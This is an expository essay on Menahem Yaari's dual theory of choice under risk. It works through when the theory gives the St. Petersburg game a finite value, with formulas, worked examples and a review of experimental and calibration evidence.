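# Yaari's dual theory of choice under risk and the St. Petersburg game

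## What is Yaari's dual theory, and how does it value a gamble?

The dual theory of choice under risk is a theory of how people value gambles. The economist Menahem Yaari published it in 1987 as an alternative to expected utility theory, the standard account. In expected utility theory, a gamble is worth the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. That theory applies a curve to the amounts of money, whereas Yaari's applies one to the probabilities and leaves the money unchanged. The St. Petersburg game is an old test case for theories of this kind. It has an infinite expected payoff, but hardly anyone would pay much to play it.

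### The game and Bernoulli's answer

A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player receives 2^n dollars: 2 dollars for heads on the first toss, 4 for heads on the second, 8 on the third. The first head comes on toss n with probability 1/2^n, so each possible ending adds (1/2^n) × 2^n = 1 dollar to the expected payoff, and the sum

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

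grows past any bound. Someone who went by expected payoff alone would give any finite sum for a single play. Yet half the time the player gets only 2 dollars, and three times in four no more than 4. It seems absurd, in the judgment of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, that a rational person should pay millions for that. Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in a letter of 1713, with a die, and Gabriel Cramer recast it with a coin in 1728.

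Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli gave the best-known answer in 1738. His paper, *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (English translation, 1954), argues that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. For a player with no other money, the ending on toss n contributes (1/2^n) × n log 2 to expected utility. These terms add up to log 4, so the game is worth 4 dollars. Under this theory, richer players should value the game more. Bernoulli's own version paid half as much at every toss; with his figures doubled to match, the game is worth about 6 dollars to someone who has 20, 8 to someone who has 200 and 12 to someone who has 2,000. But if the game pays 2^(2^n) dollars, the expected logarithm is also infinite and the problem returns.

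### What Yaari objected to

On Bernoulli's account, people turn down fair bets because the dollar they might win means less to them than the dollar they might lose. Expected utility theory explains risk aversion entirely in this way. In *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, Yaari (1987) wanted to separate people's dislike of uncertainty from the fact that losing a sheep hurts a poor man more than a rich one. He called the two "horses of different colors". When a single utility curve represents both, someone who values every dollar equally must be indifferent between a sure 50 dollars and an even chance of 100. Yaari wanted a theory in which that person could still prefer the sure 50. He was also responding to experiments that had found regular patterns of choice that no expected-utility maximizer would show.

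Wakker (1989) remarks in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance* that most people are briefly disappointed when they first hear risk aversion explained by the shape of a utility curve, because the curve seems to describe attitudes to money rather than risk.

Yaari thought that an expected-utility maximizer who values all dollars alike could not be averse to risk. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, disagree. They imagine a second good against which a person could measure the value of money when no risk is involved. The utility of money then splits into two curves, one for the value of money and one for the attitude to pure risk, so two people who value money identically may accept different gambles. If they are right, an expected-utility maximizer can value all dollars alike and still be averse to risk. But choices among money gambles reveal only the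 two curves combined, and separating them requires the second good or some proxy for it. Yaari doesn't need a second good because he assumes that the value of money is linear.

### The five axioms

Yaari derived his formula from five conditions on preferences, which *The Dual Theory*, a page of EconPort's online economics handbook, lists. The first, neutrality, is that two gambles are equally good if they give the same chance of exceeding any given amount, whatever events determine the payoffs. The second is that a person can compare any two gambles and ranks them consistently. The third, continuity, is that if one gamble is better than another, it stays better after a slight enough change in either. The fourth, monotonicity, is that a gamble is at least as good as another if it gives at least as high a chance of exceeding any given amount. Guriev (1999), in *On Microfoundations of the Dual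 Theory of Choice*, points out that expected utility theory shares these four conditions, so the two theories differ only in the fifth, which Yaari called dual independence.

In expected utility theory, the independence axiom concerns mixtures of probabilities. Suppose someone likes gamble A at least as much as gamble B. Then they should like a coin toss that gives them A on heads and a third gamble C on tails at least as much as one that gives them B on heads and C on tails. Yaari mixed the payments instead. In his version, the person should like receiving half of what A pays plus half of what C pays at least as much as receiving half of what B pays plus half of what C pays.

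Mixing the probabilities of a sure 0 and a sure 100 in equal parts gives an even chance of 0 or 100, while averaging their payments gives a sure 50.

Without some restriction, independence under mixing of payments would rule out risk aversion. Suppose that on a fair coin flip, A pays 100 dollars on heads and nothing on tails, and B pays the reverse. Both give the same chances of the same payments, so by neutrality they are equally good. Mixing A half and half with itself gives A again, and mixing B half and half with A pays 50 dollars however the coin lands. An unrestricted axiom would make these two mixtures equally good, so a sure 50 dollars would be as good as an even chance of 100.

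The problem is that B hedges A, since each pays when the other fails. Yaari's condition covers only gambles whose payments never move in opposite directions from one case to another. Such gambles are called comonotonic, and they leave as little room for hedging as possible (*Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms*, 2023). Yaari ensures this in his formal statement by ordering each gamble's payoffs from worst to best, then mixing worst with worst and best with best. Guriev restates the condition in terms of price. If two gambles cannot hedge each other, a person should be willing to pay as much for both together as they would pay for each separately, added up.

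### The formula

Guriev's restatement makes it fairly easy to see where the formula comes from. Let g(p) be the value of a ticket that pays 1 dollar with probability p. A ticket that pays d dollars in the same event is worth d × g(p), because d one-dollar tickets that all win or lose together cannot hedge one another. Any gamble that cannot lose money can be built from such tickets.

Take a gamble that pays 0, 50 or 100 dollars with chances 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. It consists of a 50-dollar ticket that pays with probability 3/4 and a second 50-dollar ticket that pays with probability 1/2, and only when the first one does. The two rise and fall together, so their values add. If g(p) = p^2, the gamble is worth

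50 × 0.5625 + 50 × 0.25 = 40.625 dollars,

against an expected payoff of 62.5.

For a gamble X with many payoffs the layers get thinner and the sum becomes an integral:

V(X) = ∫ g(P(X > t)) dt, with t running from 0 upwards.

V(X) is the dual value of X. The weighting function g never decreases, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. Preferences satisfy the five axioms exactly when they rank all gambles by V(X) for some continuous g of this kind. In the example, p^2 is the chance that two independent plays both reach a given amount, so someone with this g values a gamble as if they had to play it twice and keep the worse result.

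Weighting the probability of each payoff separately, as psychologists tried from the 1940s on, is simpler but can assign a higher value to a worse gamble. With squared probabilities, an even chance of 100 or 101 dollars would be worth 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 101 = 50.25 dollars. Cutting the 101 to 100 turns the gamble into a sure 100 dollars and nearly doubles its value, to 100. This violates stochastic dominance, the principle that a gamble is better if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of payoff and a higher chance for some level. Wakker shows that every nondecreasing weighting of single probabilities can violate this principle unless it is a straight line. The dual theory values the original gamble at 100 + 1 × 0.25 = 100.25 dollars, more than the sure 100.

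### Why a convex weighting function means risk aversion

The figure of 40.625 is also a weighted average of the three payoffs. The weight on each payoff is g of the chance of getting at least that payoff, minus g of the chance of getting more.

| Payoff | Probability | Chance of at least this much | g of that chance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.3125 |
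| 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.4375 |

The best payoff's weight is half its probability, and the worst payoff's is nearly twice its probability. This happens because g is convex, so it starts shallow and gets steeper, and the best payoffs get their weight from the shallow part.

A gamble becomes riskier, with the same expected payoff, if it pays a dollar less in some cases and a dollar more in equally probable cases where it was already paying more. When g is convex, the lost dollar falls where g is at least as steep, so the gamble's value drops or stays the same. If g were not convex, some change of this kind would raise the value. An agent therefore dislikes all such spreads exactly when g is convex. A weaker notion of risk aversion, preferring the expected payoff for sure to the gamble itself, requires only that g(p) never exceed p. The two notions coincide under expected utility but not outside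 it, as Eeckhoudt and Laeven (2021) point out in *Probability Premium and Attitude Towards Probability*.

A firm may weight its returns in this way even if it does not dislike risk. Guriev considers a firm that maximizes expected discounted cash, must fix its spending before it knows what a project will return, and pays more on loans than it earns on deposits. The firm has to borrow at the high rate when the return is poor, and earns only the low rate on its surplus when the return is good. Guriev proves that such a firm ranks projects by Yaari's formula with two weights. If it discounts at 6 per cent, borrows at 10 per cent and saves at 2 per cent, it gives a weight of about 1.04 to a dollar in the worse half of cases and about 0.96 to a dollar in the better half.

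### Why wealth drops out

Adding a sure 10 dollars to a gamble raises its value by exactly 10 dollars, because the stack of tickets gains a bottom layer that pays with probability 1, and g(1) = 1. Doubling all the payoffs doubles the value, because every layer becomes twice as thick while its probability stays the same.

Suppose someone with w dollars is considering paying b for gamble X. If they refuse, they have w. If they accept, they have w − b plus whatever X pays, which is worth w − b + V(X). They should accept as long as b is no more than V(X), so the decision doesn't depend on w. With g(p) = p^2, a clerk and a millionaire would both pay up to 40.625 dollars for the gamble in the table.

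Bernoulli gives the example of a merchant shipping goods that will fetch 10,000 rubles if they arrive. Five ships in a hundred are lost on the route, and insurance costs 800 rubles. With logarithmic utility, he should insure if the rest of his fortune is under about 5,043 rubles, and otherwise bear the risk himself. In the dual theory, his fortune doesn't affect the decision. Insurance leaves him with a certain 9,200 rubles on top of his fortune, while the uninsured goods are worth 10,000 × g(0.95) to him. If g(p) = p^2, that is 9,025 rubles, so he insures.

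This is hard to believe for individuals, as Guriev concedes. He expects people to have diminishing marginal utility and thinks the linear treatment of money suits firms and banks. The doubling rule is also odd, because it implies that anyone who gains by buying one ticket for the gamble at 40 dollars gains a thousand times as much by buying a thousand tickets on the same draw for 40,000 dollars. An expected-utility maximizer with exponential utility also has a price that doesn't depend on wealth, but that price doesn't double when the payoffs do.

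### Quiggin's more general theory

Quiggin (1982), in *A theory of anticipated utility*, weighted the chance of reaching a payoff before Yaari did. His theory, now usually called rank-dependent utility, has one function for money and another for probabilities. Quiggin (2022), in *Production under uncertainty and choice under uncertainty*, recalls the example he used. Someone's income is equally likely to be any amount, to the cent, between 20,000.01 and 21,000 dollars, and there is also one chance in 100,000 of a job that pays a million. The million is no less probable than an income of exactly 20,439.72, but it seemed reasonable to him to weight the two differently.

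In the notation used above, a gamble with payoffs x_1 to x_n has the value

Σ [g(P(X ≥ x_i)) − g(P(X > x_i))] × U(x_i),

where U is the utility of money. Quiggin's function works from the other end, on the chance of getting x_i or less, but the two versions are equivalent: if his function is f, then g(p) = 1 − f(1 − p). Set U(x) = x, and the formula is the weighted average of the table, which is Yaari's theory. Set g(p) = p, and the weights are plain probabilities, which gives expected utility. With both functions curved, the two sources of caution add up. For a player with no other money, the gamble in the table is worth 45.80 dollars under expected utility with U(x) = √x, 40.63 in the dual theory with g(p) = p^2, and only 22.18 when both apply.

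Quiggin's 1982 version also required f(1/2) = 1/2. A convex g through that midpoint must be the straight line g(p) = p, so this version could not describe Yaari's risk-averse player. Later versions dropped the requirement. Wakker (1994), in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, extended Yaari's axioms to curved utility, with separate conditions for the shapes of U and g. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, a theory of rational choice, has the same formula.

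Chambers, Liu and Wang (2024) later gave the word "dual" an exact meaning in *A duality between utility transforms and probability distortions*. They study operations that turn one probability distribution into another. Reweighting the probabilities and rescaling the payoffs commute, meaning that they give the same result in either order. They prove that reweightings are the only operations that commute with every rescaling, and that rescalings are the only ones that commute with every reweighting.

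### Gambles with a largest prize

Yaari's axioms apply to gambles whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The 1 can stand for any sum, however large, but there must be a largest prize. Wakker's extension also limits payoffs. The St. Petersburg game has no largest prize, because a long enough run of tails takes the payoff past any limit. Yaari's 1987 theory would cover the game if it stopped after forty tosses, with a top prize of about 1.1 trillion dollars. It does not cover the full game, so someone who satisfies all five axioms need not value that game by the formula, or at any finite sum. One can still write down the integral for the full game and ask whether it is finite, but this goes beyond what Yaari's axioms support. It also goes beyond Guriev's later extension to unbounded gambles, which requires a finite expected payoff.

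## When does the dual theory give the St. Petersburg game a finite value?

### Adding up the layers

For the full game the integral turns into a sum, because the chance of winning more than t dollars changes only when t passes 2, 4, 8 and so on. Every player wins at least 2 dollars, so the bottom layer is worth exactly that. The layer from 2 to 4 dollars pays only if the first toss is tails, so it is worth 2 × g(1/2). The layer from 4 to 8 dollars pays only if the first two tosses are tails, and is worth 4 × g(1/4). In general, the layer from 2^n to 2^(n+1) dollars is 2^n dollars thick and pays if the first n tosses are all tails, which has probability 1/2^n. The dual value of the game is therefore

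V = 2 + Σ 2^n × g(1/2^n), with n running from 1 upwards,

and it is finite exactly when this sum converges. Each layer is twice as thick as the one below it and half as likely to pay. If g(p) = p, the doubling and the halving cancel, every layer adds a dollar, and the infinite expected payoff is back. For a finite value, g has to shrink faster than the probability does, and by enough to make the sum converge.

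Cox and Sadiraj (2008), in *Risky Decisions in the Large and in the Small*, calculate the game's dual value payoff by payoff instead of layer by layer, giving the payoff 2^n the weight g(1/2^(n−1)) − g(1/2^n). With g(p) = p^2, the weights are 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on, and the payoffs contribute 1.50 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 3 dollars. The layers also give 2 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 3 dollars. The two methods agree in general because, if both stop at toss N, they differ only by 2^N × g(1/2^N), which vanishes as N grows whenever the sum converges.

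Equivalently, V is finite exactly when the integral of g(p)/p^2 from 0 to 1 is finite. To see this, we can split the range of p at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The integral of 1/p^2 from 1/2^(n+1) to 1/2^n is 2^n. Because g never decreases, the integral of g(p)/p^2 over the same interval is between 2^n × g(1/2^(n+1)) and 2^n × g(1/2^n). If S is the sum in the formula for V, adding up the intervals puts the whole integral between S/2 and 1 + S, so the integral and the sum are finite or infinite together. Only the behaviour of g near zero determines whether the integral is finite, since 1/p^2 is bounded everywhere else.

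### Powers of p

When g(p) = p^a, the layer for n tails is worth 2^n × 2^(−an) = 2^(−(a−1)n) dollars. These terms form a geometric series, which converges only if a is greater than 1. In that case

V = 2 + 1/(2^(a−1) − 1).

The game is worth 3 dollars at a = 2, about 4.41 at a = 1.5, about 15.9 at a = 1.1 and about 146 at a = 1.01. However large a becomes, the value stays above the 2 dollars that every player is sure to get. The value is 4 dollars at a of about 1.585, the same amount that logarithmic utility gives for a player with no other money.

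### Why risk aversion is not enough

Someone who is risk averse in Yaari's sense, meaning that g is convex, can still put an infinite value on the game. All the powers above 1 are convex, but so is g(p) = (p + p^2)/2, which makes the layer for n tails worth (1 + 1/2^n)/2 dollars. Every layer adds more than 50 cents, so the value is infinite. Risk aversion guarantees that a gamble is worth no more than its expected payoff, but the expected payoff of this game is infinite.

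The value is infinite because the slope of g at zero is 1/2, so this person weights a very small chance of a very large prize at about half its probability. Dividing an infinite sum by two, or even by a million, leaves it infinite. The sum converges only if its terms shrink to zero, so g(p)/p must go to zero as p does. A finite value therefore requires a weighting function with zero slope at zero.

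Of two functions that Yaari himself used, one gives the St. Petersburg game a finite value and the other an infinite one. Cox and Sadiraj report that he used p^2 in connection with the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality, and p/(2 − p) to explain the common ratio effect. That effect is the tendency to prefer a sure 3,000 dollars to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. The function p/(2 − p) is convex and has slope 1/2 at zero, so it gives the game an infinite value. With p^2 the game is worth 3 dollars, but cutting both chances in the same proportion never reverses a choice, so p^2 cannot produce the common ratio effect. More generally, Sejdiu's *Paradoxes, Prices, and Preferences* reports a proof, worked out with Maik Dierkes, that cumulative prospect theory cannot explain both paradoxes if its functions are continuous.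 For gambles that cannot lose money, the dual theory is a special case of that theory.

Zero slope at zero is not sufficient either. The function g(p) = p/(1 − ln p) is convex with zero slope at zero, but g(p)/p falls very slowly as p approaches zero. A one-in-a-trillion chance still gets a weight of about 3.5 per cent of its probability. The layer for n tails is worth 1/(1 + n ln 2), and these terms shrink only about as fast as 1/n, so their sum is infinite. If the denominator is squared, giving g(p) = p/(1 − ln p)^2, the terms shrink like 1/n^2 and the game is worth about 3.05 dollars.

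A more drastic way to get a finite value is to ignore small probabilities. Suppose g is zero up to p = 0.01 and then rises in a straight line to 1 at p = 1. Every layer above 128 dollars is then worth nothing, and the game is worth about 6.79 dollars. *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability* (2014) points out that when g is zero for all probabilities close enough to zero, the formula is well defined for every gamble, bounded or not.

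### A game that stops after forty tosses

No casino could pay the larger prizes. Cox and Sadiraj find that if the house can pay at most 2^25 dollars, about 33.6 million, the expected payoff is only 26 dollars. It is hardly paradoxical that someone won't pay much for such a game.

A more generous house might stop the game after forty tosses and pay 2^40 dollars to anyone who reaches the fortieth toss, whether it lands heads or tails. The sum for V then ends at n = 39.

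| Weighting function | Slope at zero | Value of the forty-toss game | Value of the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 41 | infinite |
| (p + p^2)/2 | 1/2 | 22 | infinite |
| p/(2 − p) | 1/2 | 21.80 | infinite |
| p/(1 − ln p) | 0 | 6.38 | infinite |
| p^1.1 | 0 | 15.00 | 15.93 |
| p/(1 − ln p)^2 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.05 |
| p^2 | 0 | just under 3 | 3 |

People rank differently in the two columns of values. Someone with g(p) = p^1.1 would pay more than twice as much for the forty-toss game as someone with g(p) = p/(1 − ln p), but only the second person gives the full game an infinite value. Their value grows so slowly with the maximum number of tosses that it reaches 20 dollars only at about half a million tosses.

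Suppose g(p) is p^2 for every probability down to 1/2^39, about one in 550 billion, and runs in a straight line from there to zero. This function is still convex. Someone who uses it values the forty-toss game, and every shorter one, exactly as someone with plain p^2 does. But each further toss adds 1/2^39 of a dollar, so the full game has infinite value. Whether the dual theory solves the original problem thus depends on how people weight probabilities far smaller than any they could be asked about in practice. For the forty-toss game, the difference between finite and infinite hardly matters, and the question is whether 22 dollars, say, is too much to pay.

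### When money is transformed as well

In rank-dependent utility, the layers have to be measured in utility. If U(x) = x^b, the layer from 2^n to 2^(n+1) dollars is (2^b − 1) × 2^(bn) units thick. If g behaves like p^a near zero, each layer's contribution is roughly proportional to 2^((b−a)n), and the sum converges only if b, the power of the utility function, is less than a, the power of the weighting function. Blavatskyy derived the same condition for cumulative prospect theory in *Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?* Multiplying the weighting function near zero by a constant doesn't change the condition.

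In expected utility theory a is 1, so the game has a finite value for any b below 1. With square-root utility and no other money, it is worth 5.83 dollars. In Yaari's theory b is 1, so a must be greater than 1, as in the power family. Diminishing marginal utility and the underweighting of small chances can substitute for each other here, but Yaari's theory includes only the underweighting.

The best-known estimates of the weighting function go the wrong way. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, presented cumulative prospect theory as a description of how people actually choose. For gambles that cannot lose, it has the rank-dependent formula, with utility applied to gains instead of total wealth. They fitted the weighting function

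g(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

to the choices of 25 graduate students and found a median c of 0.61. The median power of the utility function was 0.88. This weighting function is steep at both ends and flatter in the middle. Near zero its denominator is close to 1, so it behaves like p^0.61. A chance of one in a million gets about 220 times the weight that its probability would give it.

With this function, the dual theory values each layer of the St. Petersburg game at about 31 per cent more than the one below it. The forty-toss game, which has an expected payoff of 41 dollars, would be worth about 160,000 dollars. Adding the utility power of 0.88 reduces that to about 24,000 dollars, but the layers still grow by about 21 per cent a toss, so the full game has infinite value. Expected payoff gives a more plausible value for the forty-toss game than either calculation. Tversky and Kahneman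 reported a good fit only for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and the larger prizes depend on probabilities far below that range. Their estimates are not unusual, though, since only two of the eight sets that Blavatskyy collected satisfied his condition.

### Infinite value from a finite expected payoff

Expected utility theory avoids infinite values for gambles with finite expected payoffs whenever the utility function is concave. One could argue that a theory need only handle such gambles, because nobody will ever be offered an infinite expected payoff. Under cumulative prospect theory, however, a gamble with a finite expected payoff can still have infinite value, as Rieger and Wang (2006) showed in *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox*.

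Their example is a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of rare, large payoffs. Suppose a gamble always pays at least 1 dollar, and pays more than t dollars with probability t^(−1.4) for any t above 1. Half the time it pays less than 1.65 dollars, and it pays more than 100 about once in 630 plays. Its expected payoff is

1 + ∫ t^(−1.4) dt = 1 + 1/0.4 = 3.50 dollars,

with t running from 1 upwards. Under a weighting function that behaves like p^0.61 near zero, a thin layer at height t gets a weight of about t^(−0.854). The integral of that has no limit, because the exponent is closer to zero than −1. The gamble is therefore infinitely valuable in the dual theory with this function. Utility with a power of 0.88 changes the exponent only to −0.974, so the value remains infinite. With g(p) = p^2 the same gamble is worth about 1.56 dollars.

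Rieger and Wang prove that the value is finite for every gamble with a finite expected payoff if the utility power is below the weighting power, which is Blavatskyy's condition. They also suggest replacing the usual weighting functions with a cubic polynomial. In its simplest version, the polynomial has a slope between 1 and 3 at both ends, where the usual functions are infinitely steep. Combined with concave power utility, it gives a finite value to every gamble with a finite expected payoff. The St. Petersburg game would still have an infinite value in Yaari's theory, because money is untransformed there and any positive slope at zero makes the value infinite.

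For untransformed money, Huang and Wang (2024) give an exact condition for finite values in *Coherent risk measures and uniform integrability*. They study the same formula as a measure of financial risk, with a concave weighting function, which exaggerates the chance of extreme outcomes. Such a function gives every gamble with a finite expected payoff a finite value if and only if the function's slope at zero is finite. If that slope is at most c, the value of a gamble that cannot lose is at most c times its expected payoff. If the slope is infinite, some gamble with a finite expected payoff has an infinite value, even if the slope grows very slowly near zero. In their example, the weighting function is p − p ln p, and a gamble with an expected payoff of only about 2.89 has an infinite value.

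With untransformed money, an infinite slope of g at zero can give infinite value even to gambles with a finite expected payoff. This never happens for a risk-averse agent in the dual theory, because a convex g(p) never exceeds p. If the slope is positive and finite, only gambles with an infinite expected payoff can have infinite value. The St. Petersburg game can have a finite value only if the slope is zero.

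### Guriev's extension

A finite answer from the formula is still only arithmetic until some condition on preferences supports it. Guriev, in extending the axioms to every gamble with a finite expected payoff, lists the payoffs from worst to best and gives each a weight that depends on its place in the list:

V = ∫ h(q) × H(q) dq, with q running from 0 to 1.

Here H(q) is the payoff a fraction q of the way up the list, and h(q) is the slope of g at 1 − q. For g(p) = p^2, the weight h falls steadily from 2 on the worst payoffs to 0 on the best.

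Guriev's axioms require h to be bounded, which rules out weighting functions with an infinite slope. Huang and Wang found the same restriction by a different method. If the axioms apply only to gambles that also have a finite variance, the square of h need only have a finite integral, and Tversky and Kahneman's function meets this condition. The Pareto gamble above is not a counterexample, because its variance is infinite.

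Guriev's exclusion of the St. Petersburg game, whose expected payoff is infinite, matters because of how his continuity axiom measures the distance between two gambles. It lines up their payoffs from worst to best and averages the gaps. The St. Petersburg game is therefore infinitely far from every gamble the theorem covers, including every version with a maximum number of tosses, so continuity places no limit on what the full game could be worth.

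### What it takes to value the full game

Suppose someone has g(p) = p^2. Versions of the game that stop after one, two, three and four tosses are worth 2, 2.50, 2.75 and 2.875 dollars to them, and the values of longer versions approach 3 dollars. For any amount, the full game is at least as likely as each shortened version to pay more than that amount, so by monotonicity it must be worth at least 3 dollars. But the assumptions so far don't rule out a value of 1,000 dollars.

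Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, supplies the missing condition, which he calls truncation-continuity. If an unbounded gamble is better than some gamble with finitely many payoffs, it must remain better when all its payoffs above some high enough cap are reduced to that cap. The full game therefore cannot be better than a sure $3.50, because some capped version would then have to be better than $3.50, and none is. Wakker also assumes that every gamble under consideration is exactly as good as some gamble with finitely many payoffs. With these two conditions and stochastic dominance, he extends rank-dependent utility to unbounded gambles. In the dual theory with g(p) = p^2, the full game is then worth exactly $3.

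Truncation-continuity seems a reasonable requirement. Someone who violated it would pay 1,000 dollars for the full game but less than 3 dollars for the same game capped at any sum, however large. But it is an addition to Yaari's theory, and the finite solution depends on it.

The infinite values can be justified using only bounded games and monotonicity. With g(p) = (p + p^2)/2, a game that stops after 2,000 tosses is worth about 1,002 dollars, and the value grows without limit as more tosses are allowed. By monotonicity, the full game is then better than every sure amount. Someone who weights probabilities this way cannot avoid that conclusion by saying that the theory was never meant for unbounded gambles, unless they also give up monotonicity or refuse to compare the game with money.

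*Partial comonotonicity and distortion riskmetrics* (2025) lets a wider class of measures take infinite values, and one can do the same with the dual theory's formula, but it then fails to rank some gambles correctly. Under g(p) = (p + p^2)/2, the St. Petersburg game and a game that pays twice as much on every toss both have infinite value, so the formula ranks them equally, although the doubled game is plainly better. Fuchs, Schlotter and Schmidt (2017), in *On Quantile Risk Measures and Their Domain*, instead restrict each measure to the largest class of gambles on which it cannot reach plus infinity. The St. Petersburg game then has a finite value for someone with g(p) = p^2 but no defined value for someone with g(p) = (p + p^2)/2. Wakker knew of no sensible way to rank all the gambles that such a restriction leaves out.

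## Do people choose as this solution requires?

### From a price for the game to ordinary bets

In the dual theory one weighting function covers every gamble, so a price for the St. Petersburg game has consequences for much simpler bets. If g is a power of p and the game is worth V dollars, then

g(1/2) = (V − 2) / (2(V − 1)),

and an even chance of 100 dollars is worth 100 times that.

| Price of the game | Price of an even chance of 100 dollars |
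|---|---|
| 25 | 47.92 |
| 10 | 44.44 |
| 5 | 37.50 |
| 3 | 25.00 |

Very mild pessimism is enough to lower the price from infinity to 25 dollars. *The St. Petersburg Paradox Despite Risk-seeking Preferences*, by Cox, Kroll and colleagues, cites that amount as the most that people offer for a hypothetical play. A price of 3 dollars requires strong pessimism, because someone that pessimistic would value an even chance of a prize at half its expected payoff.

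Many people are at least mildly pessimistic about coin tosses. Cox and Sadiraj report that when Barberis, Huang and Thaler offered MBA students a real bet with even chances of losing 100 dollars or gaining 110, only 10 per cent took it. Anyone who refuses that bet has g(1/2) of at most 10/21. If their g is in the power family, the game is worth at most 22 dollars to them.

Outside the power family, the price someone would pay for the even chance does not determine the price they would pay for the game. Suppose someone ignores every chance below 4 per cent, and their g rises in a straight line from 0 at that point to 1 at certainty. They would also pay 47.92 dollars for the even chance of 100, but only 4.92 for the game. Someone with g(p) = (p + p^2)/2 would pay only 37.50 for the even chance but any sum for the full game. People will therefore pay little for the game only if they are strongly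 pessimistic about ordinary chances or nearly ignore small ones.

### Experiments with short games

Cox and Sadiraj describe an experiment in which people could spend their own money on nine shortened St. Petersburg games. Game N allowed at most N tosses. It paid 2^n euros if the first head came on toss n, and nothing if no head came. It cost 25 cents less than its expected payoff of N euros. The experimenters then played out one randomly chosen decision for each person, with a top prize of 512 euros.

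People turned down 47 per cent of the offers. Allowing for mistakes, the experimenters estimated that 49 per cent of the subjects were risk averse rather than risk neutral, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 67. Refusals became more common as the games got longer. The games of one and two tosses were accepted by 87 per cent of the subjects, and the game of three by 80 per cent.

The one-toss game offers an even chance of 2 euros for 75 cents. In the dual theory, people accept it only if g(1/2) is at least 0.375, which in the power family means they would pay at least 5 dollars for the full game. Anyone with g(p) = p^2 would have refused. Someone with g(p) = p^1.1, who values the full game at about 16 dollars, would accept games of up to three tosses and refuse longer ones. This is roughly the pattern in the data, although concave utility would also produce it.

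Neugebauer (2010), in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, also varied the length of the game and concluded that people neglect very small probabilities. Cox, Kroll and colleagues tried to test this explanation by reversing the payments. They offered fifteen students N euros to accept a game of at most N tosses, in which the student would pay back 2^n euros if the first head came on toss n. The longest version could cost a student 503 euros. Someone who treats tiny chances as zero should prefer the longer versions, because the large losses are improbable, but refusals increased with length.

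This result counts against rounding every small probability down to zero, but Yaari's risk-averse agent doesn't do that. A convex g gives rare large gains less weight than their probability and rare large losses more. Even the agent who ignores a 3 per cent chance of a prize gives a 3 per cent chance of the worst outcome slightly more than 3 per cent of the weight.

The short versions of the reversed game are harder to reconcile with the theory. Nine of the fifteen students accepted the one-toss version, which is a fair coin toss for 1 euro. A convex g allows this only if g(p) = p, and someone with that function would be indifferent to all nine games. However, the sample is small, and some students may have accepted for fun because only a euro was at stake.

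Cox, Kroll and colleagues also ran the reversed game with another fifty students, who stood to lose time instead of money, up to 503 extra minutes in a cabin without a phone or books. Refusals again rose with the game's length. This result looks paradoxical because 27 of 36 students in a separate group made risk-seeking choices between ordinary gambles on waiting times. But 19 of those 27 were barely risk seeking, since they first took the riskier gamble when its expected wait was only two minutes longer.

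### What small bets imply about large ones

Calibration arguments start from a pattern of choices with small stakes and work out what a theory implies for large ones. Matthew Rabin published the best-known example in 2000. Suppose someone would refuse a bet with an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining 110 at every level of wealth up to 300,000 dollars. If they maximize the expected utility of wealth, then at 290,000 dollars they must also refuse an even chance of losing 6,000 or gaining 180 million. Each refusal of the small bet means that the utility of an extra dollar falls noticeably over a couple of hundred dollars, and over a long range these falls compound until extra money is worth almost nothing.

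The dual theory has no such difficulty, because wealth does not affect the decision. Someone with g(1/2) = 10/21 never gains by taking the small bet, however rich they are, but will accept an even chance of losing 6,000 dollars or winning more than 6,600.

*Is there a plausible theory for decision under risk?* (Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which 40 people in Calcutta chose between a sure sum of x rupees and an even chance of x + 90 or x − 50, for six values of x from 50 to 5,000. Fifty rupees was about a day's pay for students there. An estimated 82 per cent preferred the sure sum at every value of x. Concave utility with untransformed probabilities implies that these people would also prefer 1,000 rupees to an even chance of 50 or 32 billion. The dual theory implies only that their g(1/2) is at most 5/14. If g is in the power family, they would then value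 the St. Petersburg game at 4.50 dollars or less. In two similar experiments, with smaller gains relative to the losses, an estimated share of roughly half the participants always preferred the sure sum.

Sadiraj found the corresponding problem for probability weighting. In an experiment in Magdeburg that Cox and Sadiraj report, people made nine choices, numbered i = 1 to 9. Option A paid 40 euros with probability i/10 and otherwise nothing. Option B paid 40 euros with probability (i − 1)/10, 10 euros with probability 2/10 and otherwise nothing. Under the dual theory, someone who likes B at least as much as A must have

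g((i + 1)/10) − g(i/10) ≥ 3 × [g(i/10) − g((i − 1)/10)].

Each choice of B therefore means that one step of g is at least three times as large as the step before. After nine such choices, the last step is at least 19,683 times the first, and g(1/2) is at most 1/244. Such a person would pay at most 41 cents for an even chance of 100 euros. If g is convex, seven choices of B in a row cap the price at 1.58 euros, and an estimated 81 per cent of the subjects fitted that pattern, with a 90 per cent interval from 66 to 95. Expected utility theory can account for all nine choices, because each depends only on whether the person prefers 10 euros for sure to an even chance of 40.

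This is strong evidence against the dual theory as a description of individuals. For most people, g(1/2) must be below 0.016 to fit the Magdeburg choices but at least 0.375 to fit the choices in the one-toss game. Unless the two groups were very different, no convex g fits most people in both.

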